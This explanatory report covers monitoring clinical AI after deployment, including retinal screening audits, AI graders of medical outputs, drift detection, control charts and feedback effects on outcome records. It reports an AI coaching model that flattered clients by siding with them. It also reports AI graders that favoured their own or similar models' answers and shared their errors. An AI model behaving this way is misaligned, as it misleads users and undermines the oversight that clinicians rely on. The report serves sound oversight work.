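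That scale measures what could have happened if someone had followed the advice. Emergency departments often grade errors instead by what the patient went on to need, from no immediate action to intensive care. Potential harm is the better measure of whether a system is safe, because some patients escape injury by luck, but it is harder to agree on. When Chen and colleagues asked ten graders whether each of 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, the kappa was only 0.16. A hospital that publishes a harm rate should therefore say who graded the errors and by what rules.

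### Google's retinal screening in India

Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA) checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. It has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, India. ARDA refers patients to a specialist if it finds at least moderate retinopathy, finds signs of macular oedema (swelling in the centre of the retina), or cannot grade the photograph. At the diabetes clinics in the programme, patients have their retinas photographed and the images graded by ARDA, but they do not have a full eye examination.

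*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which the organisers drew roughly 400 images at random, about once a quarter, from all the sites using the algorithm. The published results cover 4,537 patients, with one image each, at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each image.

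ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages, was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%), and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 patients with these stages as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so all four were still referred. When macular oedema was included, ARDA failed to refer 3.7% of patients with any sight-threatening disease, and all the missed cases were oedema.

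Zero missed referrals among 146 patients is a good result, but it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would have failed to refer around 450 others.

The review also found that ARDA could not grade 21% of the photographs for retinopathy, compared with 13% for the ophthalmologists, a problem that a sensitivity figure would not show. Among people over 60, ARDA rejected about a third. Referring these patients is safe, but it takes up specialists' time in a region with too few specialists.

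Two features of the design may make the results look better or steadier than they are. First, the analysis included only images on which all three ophthalmologists agreed. Disputed images are probably the hard ones, on which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Second, the published sample contains only about eight patients with severe or proliferative disease per quarter. If sensitivity had dropped to 80% for one quarter, there would still have been a 50% chance of seeing at most one error. Pooling four and a half years of data gives a reliable average but could hide a few bad months.

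Several authors work for Google or its sister company Verily, and the results came out 20 months after the last image. Still, Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report of its kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology, and they recommend that other companies publish the same data.

### 350,000 coaching conversations

The specialists in the Indian review read a random selection of images. Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, instead uses AI to select which conversations a clinician should review. Its AI coach talks to clients between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes ten months of use, covering 352,649 conversations. No human approves the coach's replies, but a separate AI model monitors for danger and can pause the conversation, display crisis resources and alert the therapist.

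Afterwards, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection, giving priority to safety events and sampling low-scoring or unusually long conversations at higher rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to see how much the automated scoring misses.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in the conversations the AI had flagged as in the others. Scult and colleagues conclude that flagging captures a substantial proportion of the problems, but the ratio alone cannot show this, because the proportion also depends on how many conversations the AI flags. If it flags 5% of conversations, only 17% of the poor ones will be among them. It would have to flag 20% to capture half. Scult and colleagues publish neither the share flagged nor the number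 of conversations clinicians read, so the random sample may be more important than their account suggests.

The clinicians' reading led to two useful fixes. They noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the model's thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes with other people. Its memory of earlier conversation made this worse, because the coach gradually adopted the client's view. The company shortened the memory, and the coach's scores for avoiding flattery improved. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it, so an outside review of these improvements would be useful.

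### AI as the first reviewer

The main attraction of an AI grader is that it can review every consultation. In the Kenyan clinics, the human panel reviewed 1,469. The AI tool's advice there cost about half a US cent per consultation. Even at ten times that price, AI grading of all 36,670 consultations in which clinicians used the tool would cost about $2,000.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of language models that grade other systems' medical outputs. In studies that compared the graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. AI graders may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or whichever of two answers comes first. Hiding the answers' sources and shuffling their order reduce some of these biases.

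A hospital cannot assume that an AI grader will err on the side of caution. Chen and colleagues' AI grader rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physician-based reference standard. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found the opposite tendency. He removed part of the patient's question from medical conversations and asked whether the AI's reply showed suitable caution. Four AI graders approved 66% to 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the comparison also depends on which clinician is used.

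The choice of AI grader can matter even more. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28% to 30% of the time. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, since a model that is good at judging completeness may be poor at judging safety.

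The more serious problem is that an AI grader may make the same mistakes as the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its rankings correlated negatively with those of human specialists.

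In the worked example, the system missed about 90 abnormal X-rays. A grader that overlooks 20% of errors, independently of the system, would leave 18 of them undiscovered. A grader built on the same model as the system might leave nearly all 90 undiscovered, and the hospital would measure an error rate close to zero. Using another developer's model for the grader should help. Adding more AI graders gives less protection than it seems to, since they may agree only because they miss the same errors.

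People therefore need to read a random sample of the cases that the AI graders passed, as well as those they flagged, and weight the results as before. They will still miss some errors. Fang and colleagues used five models to check software that detects bleeding in the brain. When the five were wrong, the images were usually hard for radiologists too, for example because the bleed was extremely faint. A later scan might reveal such an error even if rereading the first scan would not.

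### What a late review can do for the patient

A review can improve a system at any time, but it can change the care of the patient whose case is reviewed only while the error can still be corrected. That period might be hours for a brain bleed and weeks for a slow-growing tumour. The Kenyan panel began recruiting in January 2025 to review consultations from July to September 2024. By January, anyone given an unnecessary course of antibiotics at those consultations would have finished it.

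Hospitals have long corrected errors in emergency radiology within a day or so. In many teaching hospitals, a trainee reads scans overnight and a senior radiologist checks them later. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* describes how a patient with a headache might go home after a trainee reads the head scan as normal. If the final reading, up to 36 hours later, shows a bleed, the hospital has to find the patient quickly.

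*Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports on emergency patients whom a Seoul hospital recalled because the senior radiologist disagreed with the trainee about a CT or MRI scan. The hospital recalled 759 of 171,419 patients for this reason, and the researchers could follow up 686. About a quarter of those needed no immediate action, 147 (21.4%) needed admission, and 41 (6.0%) had a serious consequence, which in 40 cases was a delayed operation. None died in hospital within 30 days.

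Patients whose final report took more than nine hours were more likely to need admission (24.4%, compared with 17.2% of the others). The difference remained after statistical adjustment, but it does not prove that the delay made them sicker. Serious consequences were no more common after late reports. For AI that reports scans unsupervised, a next-day check of urgent cases could protect patients in ways a monthly panel cannot. A hospital could do both, using the fast check to help individual patients and the slower one to take account of biopsy results and later diagnoses.

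Someone also has to recall the patient. In Seoul, the senior radiologist telephones a designated doctor about critical errors, and the reporting system automatically texts the physicians on call. At a hospital described in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, the emergency doctor on the day shift decides which patients to call back, and nurses make the calls. If reviewers work from anonymised records, someone at the hospital must be able to identify the patient. In Kenya, the clinics' quality team checked the follow-up records of patients whose consultations had included harmful advice and found no resulting injuries. But those records might not show what happened to patients who later went to another clinic.

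Sometimes a review comes too late to allow an earlier diagnosis, but staff can still tell the patient the truth. NHS breast screening units review interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one is due. The guidance in *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* sets a limit of six months from diagnosis. According to *Interval cancers explained infographic*, of every 100 cancers reviewed, most readers would have detected 7 on the earlier mammogram, and those women should receive a formal apology. Another 13 showed only subtle changes that most readers would have missed, and those women can have the findings if they ask.

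That test will need some thought when software has cleared the mammogram without a radiologist. If most radiologists would have seen the tumour, the hospital clearly owes the woman an apology. It is less obvious what to tell her if most would have missed it, but the hospital chose the software because it was expected to detect more cancers than radiologists do.

The hospital must also correct the record and, if a software fault caused the error, may have to check earlier patients' cases too. Under the US smear rule, a laboratory that finds a significant discrepancy affecting current care must notify the patient's physician and issue an amended report. Hospitals should do the same for AI reports and send the amendment to everyone who received the original. Otherwise, a family doctor may rely on the original report of a normal X-ray the next time the patient comes in with a cough.

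## Tracking performance across groups of patients

Amending a report corrects one patient's record, but a hospital has to count results across many patients to find out whether the software makes more mistakes than it did last year. Few hospitals do this thoroughly. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, in 2024 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after installation, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. A chief medical informatics officer interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and began by checking each model once a year. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found that practical guidance is also scarce.

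### What to measure, and how soon the answer comes

| Measure | Example | When the hospital can know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of images from a new scanner | Same day |
| Outputs | Share of X-rays the AI calls normal | Same day |
| Errors against an expert reading | Misses in a sample that radiologists reread | Days to weeks |
| Errors against a later diagnosis | Cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram | Months to two years or more |
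| Calibration | Deaths among patients given a 10% risk | When the period predicted has ended |
| Health outcomes | Deaths, emergency admissions, late-stage cancers | Months to years |

A hospital can automate the first two. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) suggests checking that each image is of the right type and body part, that the scanner settings are within set bounds, and that the image is not too noisy or blurred. Counting outputs also helps. If the SickKids kidney model had gone into live use with its file-format fault, a daily count would have shown that it was classifying every kidney as obstructed.

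Even a count of how often the software runs can reveal a problem. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 imaging algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weekly count for two of them fell to zero. Images had stopped reaching the software, in one case because someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and in the other because the hospital had changed its computer systems. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, the team often heard about missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them, but with an autonomous system there may be no radiologist waiting.

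**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 1,000 patients an average 10% risk of dying within two weeks, about 100 should die, though the number would usually vary between 80 and 120 by chance. If 130 die, the model is underestimating the risk. Its AUC may not have changed, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. A hospital using such a model has to wait six months to check its calibration.

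One way to get a reference standard on the same day is to scan a test object whose contents are already known. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes scans of a model patient with three aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), taken at various radiation doses and with different image processing. A commercial AI system marked one aneurysm in 92.9% of scans, another in 74.6% and the third in 2.4%. Neuroradiologists could see all three at every dose above a very low level. A hospital could repeat such a test whenever it changes a scanner, though one test object cannot represent the variety of real patients.

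Health outcomes matter most to patients, but many things besides the AI affect them, and the AI can distort them by influencing treatment. At Stanford Health Care, monitoring plans cover whether a system is running properly, is accurate and still benefits anyone. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each plan name the measures, the dates for reviewing them and the person who must act if the measures change. A hospital should break down every measure in the table by site and by patient group, although the smaller numbers in each group make it harder to tell a real change from chance.

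### Telling a rise in errors from bad luck

Suppose a system normally makes errors in 5% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise, known as 80% **power**. The number of cases it has to review is:

***n* = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 383**

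The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal curve values for the 5% and the 80%, respectively. In 383 cases, the hospital expects about 19 errors if nothing has changed and 31 if the error rate is now 8%. It should investigate if it finds 27 or more.

Tracking rarer errors takes far more reading. Radiologists would have to reread roughly 3,200 cleared X-rays, or all of them for about three months, to notice if the rate of significant misses doubled from the one in 400 found in the British silent trial.

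As in pre-use validation, the cases must come from the group being assessed. If that group makes up a tenth of patients, a random sample needs about 3,830 cases to include 383 from the group. Sampling the group separately takes only 383 cases, but the hospital must then weight the results when it calculates an overall rate.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. A hospital that runs this test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it tests ten groups every month, it should expect six a year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports simulations in which repeated tests with no correction pushed the false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%. One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Cutting the false-alarm chance to 0.5% for each of ten groups keeps the monthly chance of any false alarm near 5%, but raises the number of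 cases needed in each group from 383 to 693.

### A running score for errors

A control chart updates a score after every case, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a full batch. The **CUSUM** chart, short for cumulative sum, is a common choice for following surgeons' results, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, it works like this:

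1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each error, add ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.47.
3. For each correct case, add ln(0.92/0.95), which lowers the score by 0.03 (more exactly, 0.032).
4. If the score would fall below zero, set it to zero.
5. If the score reaches a preset limit, investigate.

Suppose the first case is an error, the next ten are correct and the next two are errors. The score rises to 0.47, falls to 0.15, then rises to 0.62 and 1.09. It takes about 15 correct cases to cancel one error. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct cases for each error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 8%, there are fewer than 12, so it climbs. Without the reset at zero, a long run with few errors would push the score so low that a new fault might take months to show.

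The limit determines how often the chart raises a false alarm and how quickly it detects a real fault. The approximate averages below assume that the hospital reviews 100 cases a week.

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Time to notice a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,800 cases (28 weeks) | 270 cases (under 3 weeks) |
| 4 | 8,400 cases (84 weeks) | 390 cases (4 weeks) |
| 5 | 24,000 cases (over 4 years) | 520 cases (5 weeks) |

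Raising the limit from 3 to 5 adds about two and a half weeks of delay and makes false alarms nearly nine times rarer. The higher limit is usually better, because staff who investigate two false alarms a year may be slow to investigate the third alarm. The lower limit may still be better if the errors can kill patients.

With a limit of 4, the chart gives false alarms about as rarely as a separate test on each batch of 383 cases, but it detects a serious fault much sooner. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the score would reach 4 after about 60 cases.

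*Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* points out that a plain CUSUM chart may also signal because the patients have changed. A risk-adjusted chart sets each step according to how likely an error was for that patient. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of an error, an error adds 0.67 to the score in an easy case with an expected error rate of 2%, and 0.51 in a hard case with an expected rate of 20%. A correct result lowers the score more in the hard case than in the easy one.

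### How often to review

A hospital can calculate the longest delay it can accept from the number of extra errors it will tolerate. If a system produces 400 outputs a day, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% adds 12 errors a day. If the hospital will tolerate at most 200 extra errors and needs three days to act, it has just under 14 days to notice the fault. Reviewing 383 cases in that time means reviewing 28 a day, or 7% of all outputs.

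If the hospital has enough reviewers for only ten cases a day, reviewing 383 cases will take 38 days, and the fault could cause nearly 500 extra errors in that time. The hospital must then find more reviewers, tolerate more false alarms, or accept that it can catch only bigger faults in time. For example, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes only about 50 cases.

Reviewing more often does not help much by itself. At 28 cases a day, a weekly test would cover 196 cases and have only about a 60% chance of detecting the rise to 8%, with twice as many opportunities for a false alarm. Even the fortnightly test misses the rise one time in five, and the fault then continues until the next review.

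Some measures need checking more often than others. The Mayo Clinic uses automatic alerts to check for technical failures every day, looks at trends in use, failures and inputs every week, and reviews each algorithm in full once a year. For an autonomous system, a hospital could add a batch of rereads to a CUSUM chart every week. Comparing the system's results with cancer diagnoses once or twice a year would be enough, because those records accumulate slowly.

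### Drift in practice

A much-quoted study found that 91% of machine learning models got worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that the study tested 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will deteriorate. Some medical systems hold up reasonably well. The AUC of one tool for diagnosing COVID-19 stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74.

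The arrival of COVID-19 produced the best-known change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Within about three weeks, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, following complaints from nurses.

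The hospitals' combined figures show why a rate is better than a count. In the week after the first cases, the number of alerts per day fell slightly, from 921 to 911, because the hospitals had fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%. It reached 15% a week later. Anyone tracking the share could have started investigating a week or two before the alerts were paused.

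Price writes that sepsis systems performed dramatically worse in 2020. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the figures from the 24 hospitals cannot confirm this. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

Other changes are much less dramatic. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel uses to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, automatic monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The researchers reran the model with and without a correction. The shift seems to have done little harm, since they warn that the same shift in a more influential input could have affected the final score.

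### Estimating performance without a reference standard

Some researchers try to avoid waiting for a reference standard by using the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated system gives 1,000 X-rays an average 98% chance of being normal, about 20 of them should be abnormal. If a failing scanner then produces blurred images, the average might fall to 96%, and the estimate would double to 40. The hospital can update this figure daily without a radiologist reading the images.

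The method fails under **concept drift**, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. Suppose a new disease causes faint shadows that the software classifies as normal lung, and 50 of the 1,000 X-rays are now abnormal. The average confidence could stay at 98%, and the estimate would still be 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates break down under concept drift, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) concludes that only new cases with known answers can reveal it. Confidence can also mislead without drift. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that medical imaging models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

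Agreement with other models is another possible signal. To check brain-bleed software, Fang and colleagues ran five other models on each scan and used the share that agreed with the software as a confidence score. This works even if the manufacturer keeps the software's internal details secret. But where bleeds were rare and the software had found none, so many warnings were false that their burden often outweighed their benefit. Software that clears normal scans without a radiologist would mostly operate under those conditions. The method also worked less well for some sex, age and race groups.

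A third approach is to look for changes in the inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues measured how unusual each image was and plotted the daily average on a CUSUM chart. In a simulation, the chart detected within a day that children's chest X-rays had entered a stream of adult ones.

Subtler changes are harder to detect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested several methods on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. Their combined check of images and outputs detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, while the AI's average AUC hardly changed. They then artificially changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images, the check detected a 40% increase in male patients,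 but with 500 it fell far short of detecting it. The five sites in the British silent trial together took about 23 days to produce 4,000 X-rays, so an average site alone would need almost four months.

A hospital can also miss a shift in its data if it compares data over too long a period. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied a death-prediction model to the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no significant shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time showed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

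A hospital can also monitor the AI's outputs. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, plotted the findings of two commercial chest X-ray systems on risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, using 898 past X-rays from one NHS site. They adjusted for age and sex, and set each limit by simulation so that a stable system would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings were stable, but four charts crossed their limits, including one for a system that had begun to report more masses in the central chest. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for multiple testing, so some signals may be due to chance. They had planned the same analysis at a second site, but the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted it.

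Luis and colleagues also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's results. At the second site, the estimated acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have started checking its results less carefully. A hospital that uses such readers to measure errors could see its measured error rate fall without any improvement in the software.

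*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) concludes that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm. These methods are therefore best used to prompt an early reread by radiologists, as Kore and colleagues also suggest. They cannot replace the regular rereads, because some faults change neither the inputs nor the model's confidence.

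### A steady average

A hospital that rereads a random sample can also miss a fault if it looks only at the overall error rate. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that takes a tenth of its images. The AI performs poorly on these images, but a software update has made it slightly more accurate on the rest. The table shows errors per 10,000 outputs.

| | Outputs | Errors before | Errors after |
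|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 360 (4%) |
| New scanner | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 140 (14%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

The error rate for patients on the new scanner has almost tripled, but the overall rate is still 5%. A larger random sample would only measure the overall rate more precisely. A sample of 383 would include about 38 images from the new scanner, with five errors instead of two, and reviewers could easily dismiss the difference as chance.

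An algorithm at the Mayo Clinic that outlines arteries in the head and neck had a similar problem. It failed to produce any output on a growing share of scans through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The annual review found that many came from new CT scanners, whose images were often larger and made of thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outline themselves, which raised the typical turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

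In the Toronto study, one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one used for heart failure and the other for blood clots. After each change, the model became worse at predicting deaths among patients in several disease groups. The change in heart failure testing cut its AUC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the change in clot testing cut it by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

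Averages across findings can hide as much as averages across patients. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of X-rays from one hospital site, the AI's average scores across 14 findings moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings changed more. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring language models by general capability instead of task by task. This would save a lot of work for a hospital that uses one model for dozens of jobs, but a single score for summarising could also hide a decline on one type of document, such as paediatric discharge notes.

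A hospital can't test every possible group of patients, so it should choose the main ones in advance, such as those defined by site, scanner model, age band, sex, ethnicity and the most dangerous diagnoses. Some of these groups will still be too small to assess quickly. If a hospital sees 200 patients a year from one group, it will take nearly two years to collect 383 cases, even if reviewers read every one. Pooling results with other hospitals that use the same software version would be quicker, but the combined average could hide a fault at one hospital.

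## When outcome records give the wrong answer

Larger samples do not help if the AI has changed the recorded outcomes. A doctor who sees a warning about a patient usually acts on it, and the records then show what happened after the doctor acted. Researchers call this effect **performativity**.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment reduces the number who deteriorate to 25. The alert's true positive predictive value is 50%, but the value calculated from the records is 25%. If another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged, the alert's true sensitivity is 50 of 70 (71%), but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 25 of 45 (56%). A hospital that trusts its records might switch off an alert that helps doctors prevent deterioration in 25 of every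 100 patients it flags.

A trial of 15,965 hospital patients shows how large this effect can be. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), an AI system read the patients' heart tracings and, in the alert group, warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. Among patients the AI classed as high risk, the alert cut the death rate by 31% (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%), so about 30% fewer of the AI's warnings came true when physicians could see them.

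Retraining a model on such records can undo the benefit. The updated model would estimate a 25% risk for patients like the 100, and might stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop giving the extra treatment, and 50 in 100 would again deteriorate.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

The more dangerous error is to count a prediction as correct when it may have helped cause the outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts survival in severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. The prediction looks right, and after retraining on deaths like this one, the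 model predicts 0% for the next such patient. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find out whether it would now help these patients because none of them receive it.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC stays the same or rises. Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. It now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are expected to live longest, to spare the others the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit most. The table adds hypothetical numbers.

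| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC improves because the gap between the two groups has widened.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and the treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no;
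- the hospital previously treated everyone or no one;
- it now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off, which changes care for one group but not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Few hospitals fit this description, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model is introduced. But in computer experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with a stable or rising AUC even with ordinary treatment effects. The proof also does not depend on the model's AUC on past records, so a good score in pre-use validation does not rule out harm.

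A rise in AUC after a hospital introduces a model can mean harm or benefit, depending on how the model changed treatment. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, a rise means harm and a fall means benefit. If it used to treat no one and now treats patients with a good predicted outcome, a rise means benefit. This rule can help a hospital judge a model it introduced without a proper trial, but van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend it for evaluating new ones.

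Calibration is more informative here. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survived, so a calibration check would have revealed a change. But a model that helps patients loses calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because the changes had no effect. A hospital therefore has to ask whether patients did better or worse than predicted, and whether something other than the model could explain the difference.

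A poor score doesn't show that a model helped doctors prevent the outcomes it predicted. Epic's first sepsis model had a low AUC at Michigan, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that beneficial treatment might help to explain results like this. But the model did almost as badly when it later ran silently at one health system and no doctor could act on its predictions.

### Missing tests and copied words

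Records can also mislead when the AI's result determines who gets a further test. Suppose software reads 10,000 chest X-rays, including those of 100 people with lung cancer. It flags 80 of the 100, whose cancers are confirmed by CT, and clears the other 20, who go home without a scan. If the hospital counts only cancers confirmed by those scans, the software appears to have caught all of them. If 5 of the 20 return with symptoms within a year and are counted too, its measured sensitivity is 80 of 85, or 94%, still well above the true figure of 80%. This is **verification bias**, which arises when a test's result affects who gets a definitive diagnosis.

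Longer follow-up reduces the bias but rarely removes it. A Dutch study of telephone triage for chest pain, *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, has full records only for patients sent on to hospital, so it extended the follow-up to pick up delayed diagnoses. Cancer registries help because they include patients who later go to a different hospital. Yet the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only seven of 13 studies had linked women with a clear screening result to a registry.

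The AI may also influence the diagnosis that reviewers later use to judge it. If a radiologist copies "probable pneumonia" from an AI draft, and a reviewer uses the signed report as the reference standard, the reviewer is comparing the AI's output with itself. A prediction can also influence the decision it is meant to predict. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model predicted readmission.

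*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment that added AI-written notes to hospital records from before such notes existed. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into later AI summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. The notes were artificial, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in hospitals today. The possibility of copied errors is another reason for reviewers to judge the original image or a recording of the consultation before they see the AI's answer.

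The same problem affects AI graders once a team uses their scores to choose between versions of a system. The team will tend to keep whichever version makes errors the grader overlooks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by the AI grader. The prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The paper recommends comparing the old and new versions on cases that nobody used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are assessing or what score the grader gave.

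### Hiding the output for some patients

The most reliable way to separate the AI's accuracy from the effect of treatment is to run it on every patient but hide its output for a random share of them. Unlike a silent trial, this continues while the system is in use. In the alert example, 50% of the flagged patients whose alerts were hidden would deteriorate, which is the true predictive value. The benefit of showing alerts is the difference between that 50% and the 25% of flagged patients who would deteriorate when their alerts were visible.

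This method harms some patients in the hidden group. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 flagged patients. If the treatment works as well as in the example, about 24 of them will deteriorate when treatment would have prevented it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping such a group to retrain risk scores safely, and gives methods for choosing its size. The group has to be large enough to produce a good new score, but a larger group leaves more patients without the old one.

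Hiding an alert is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps, and much harder once a trial has shown that it saves lives. A finding such as a collapsed lung should never stay hidden. A hospital can limit the risk to patients by testing at intervals, as *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests, with a set number of cases each time.

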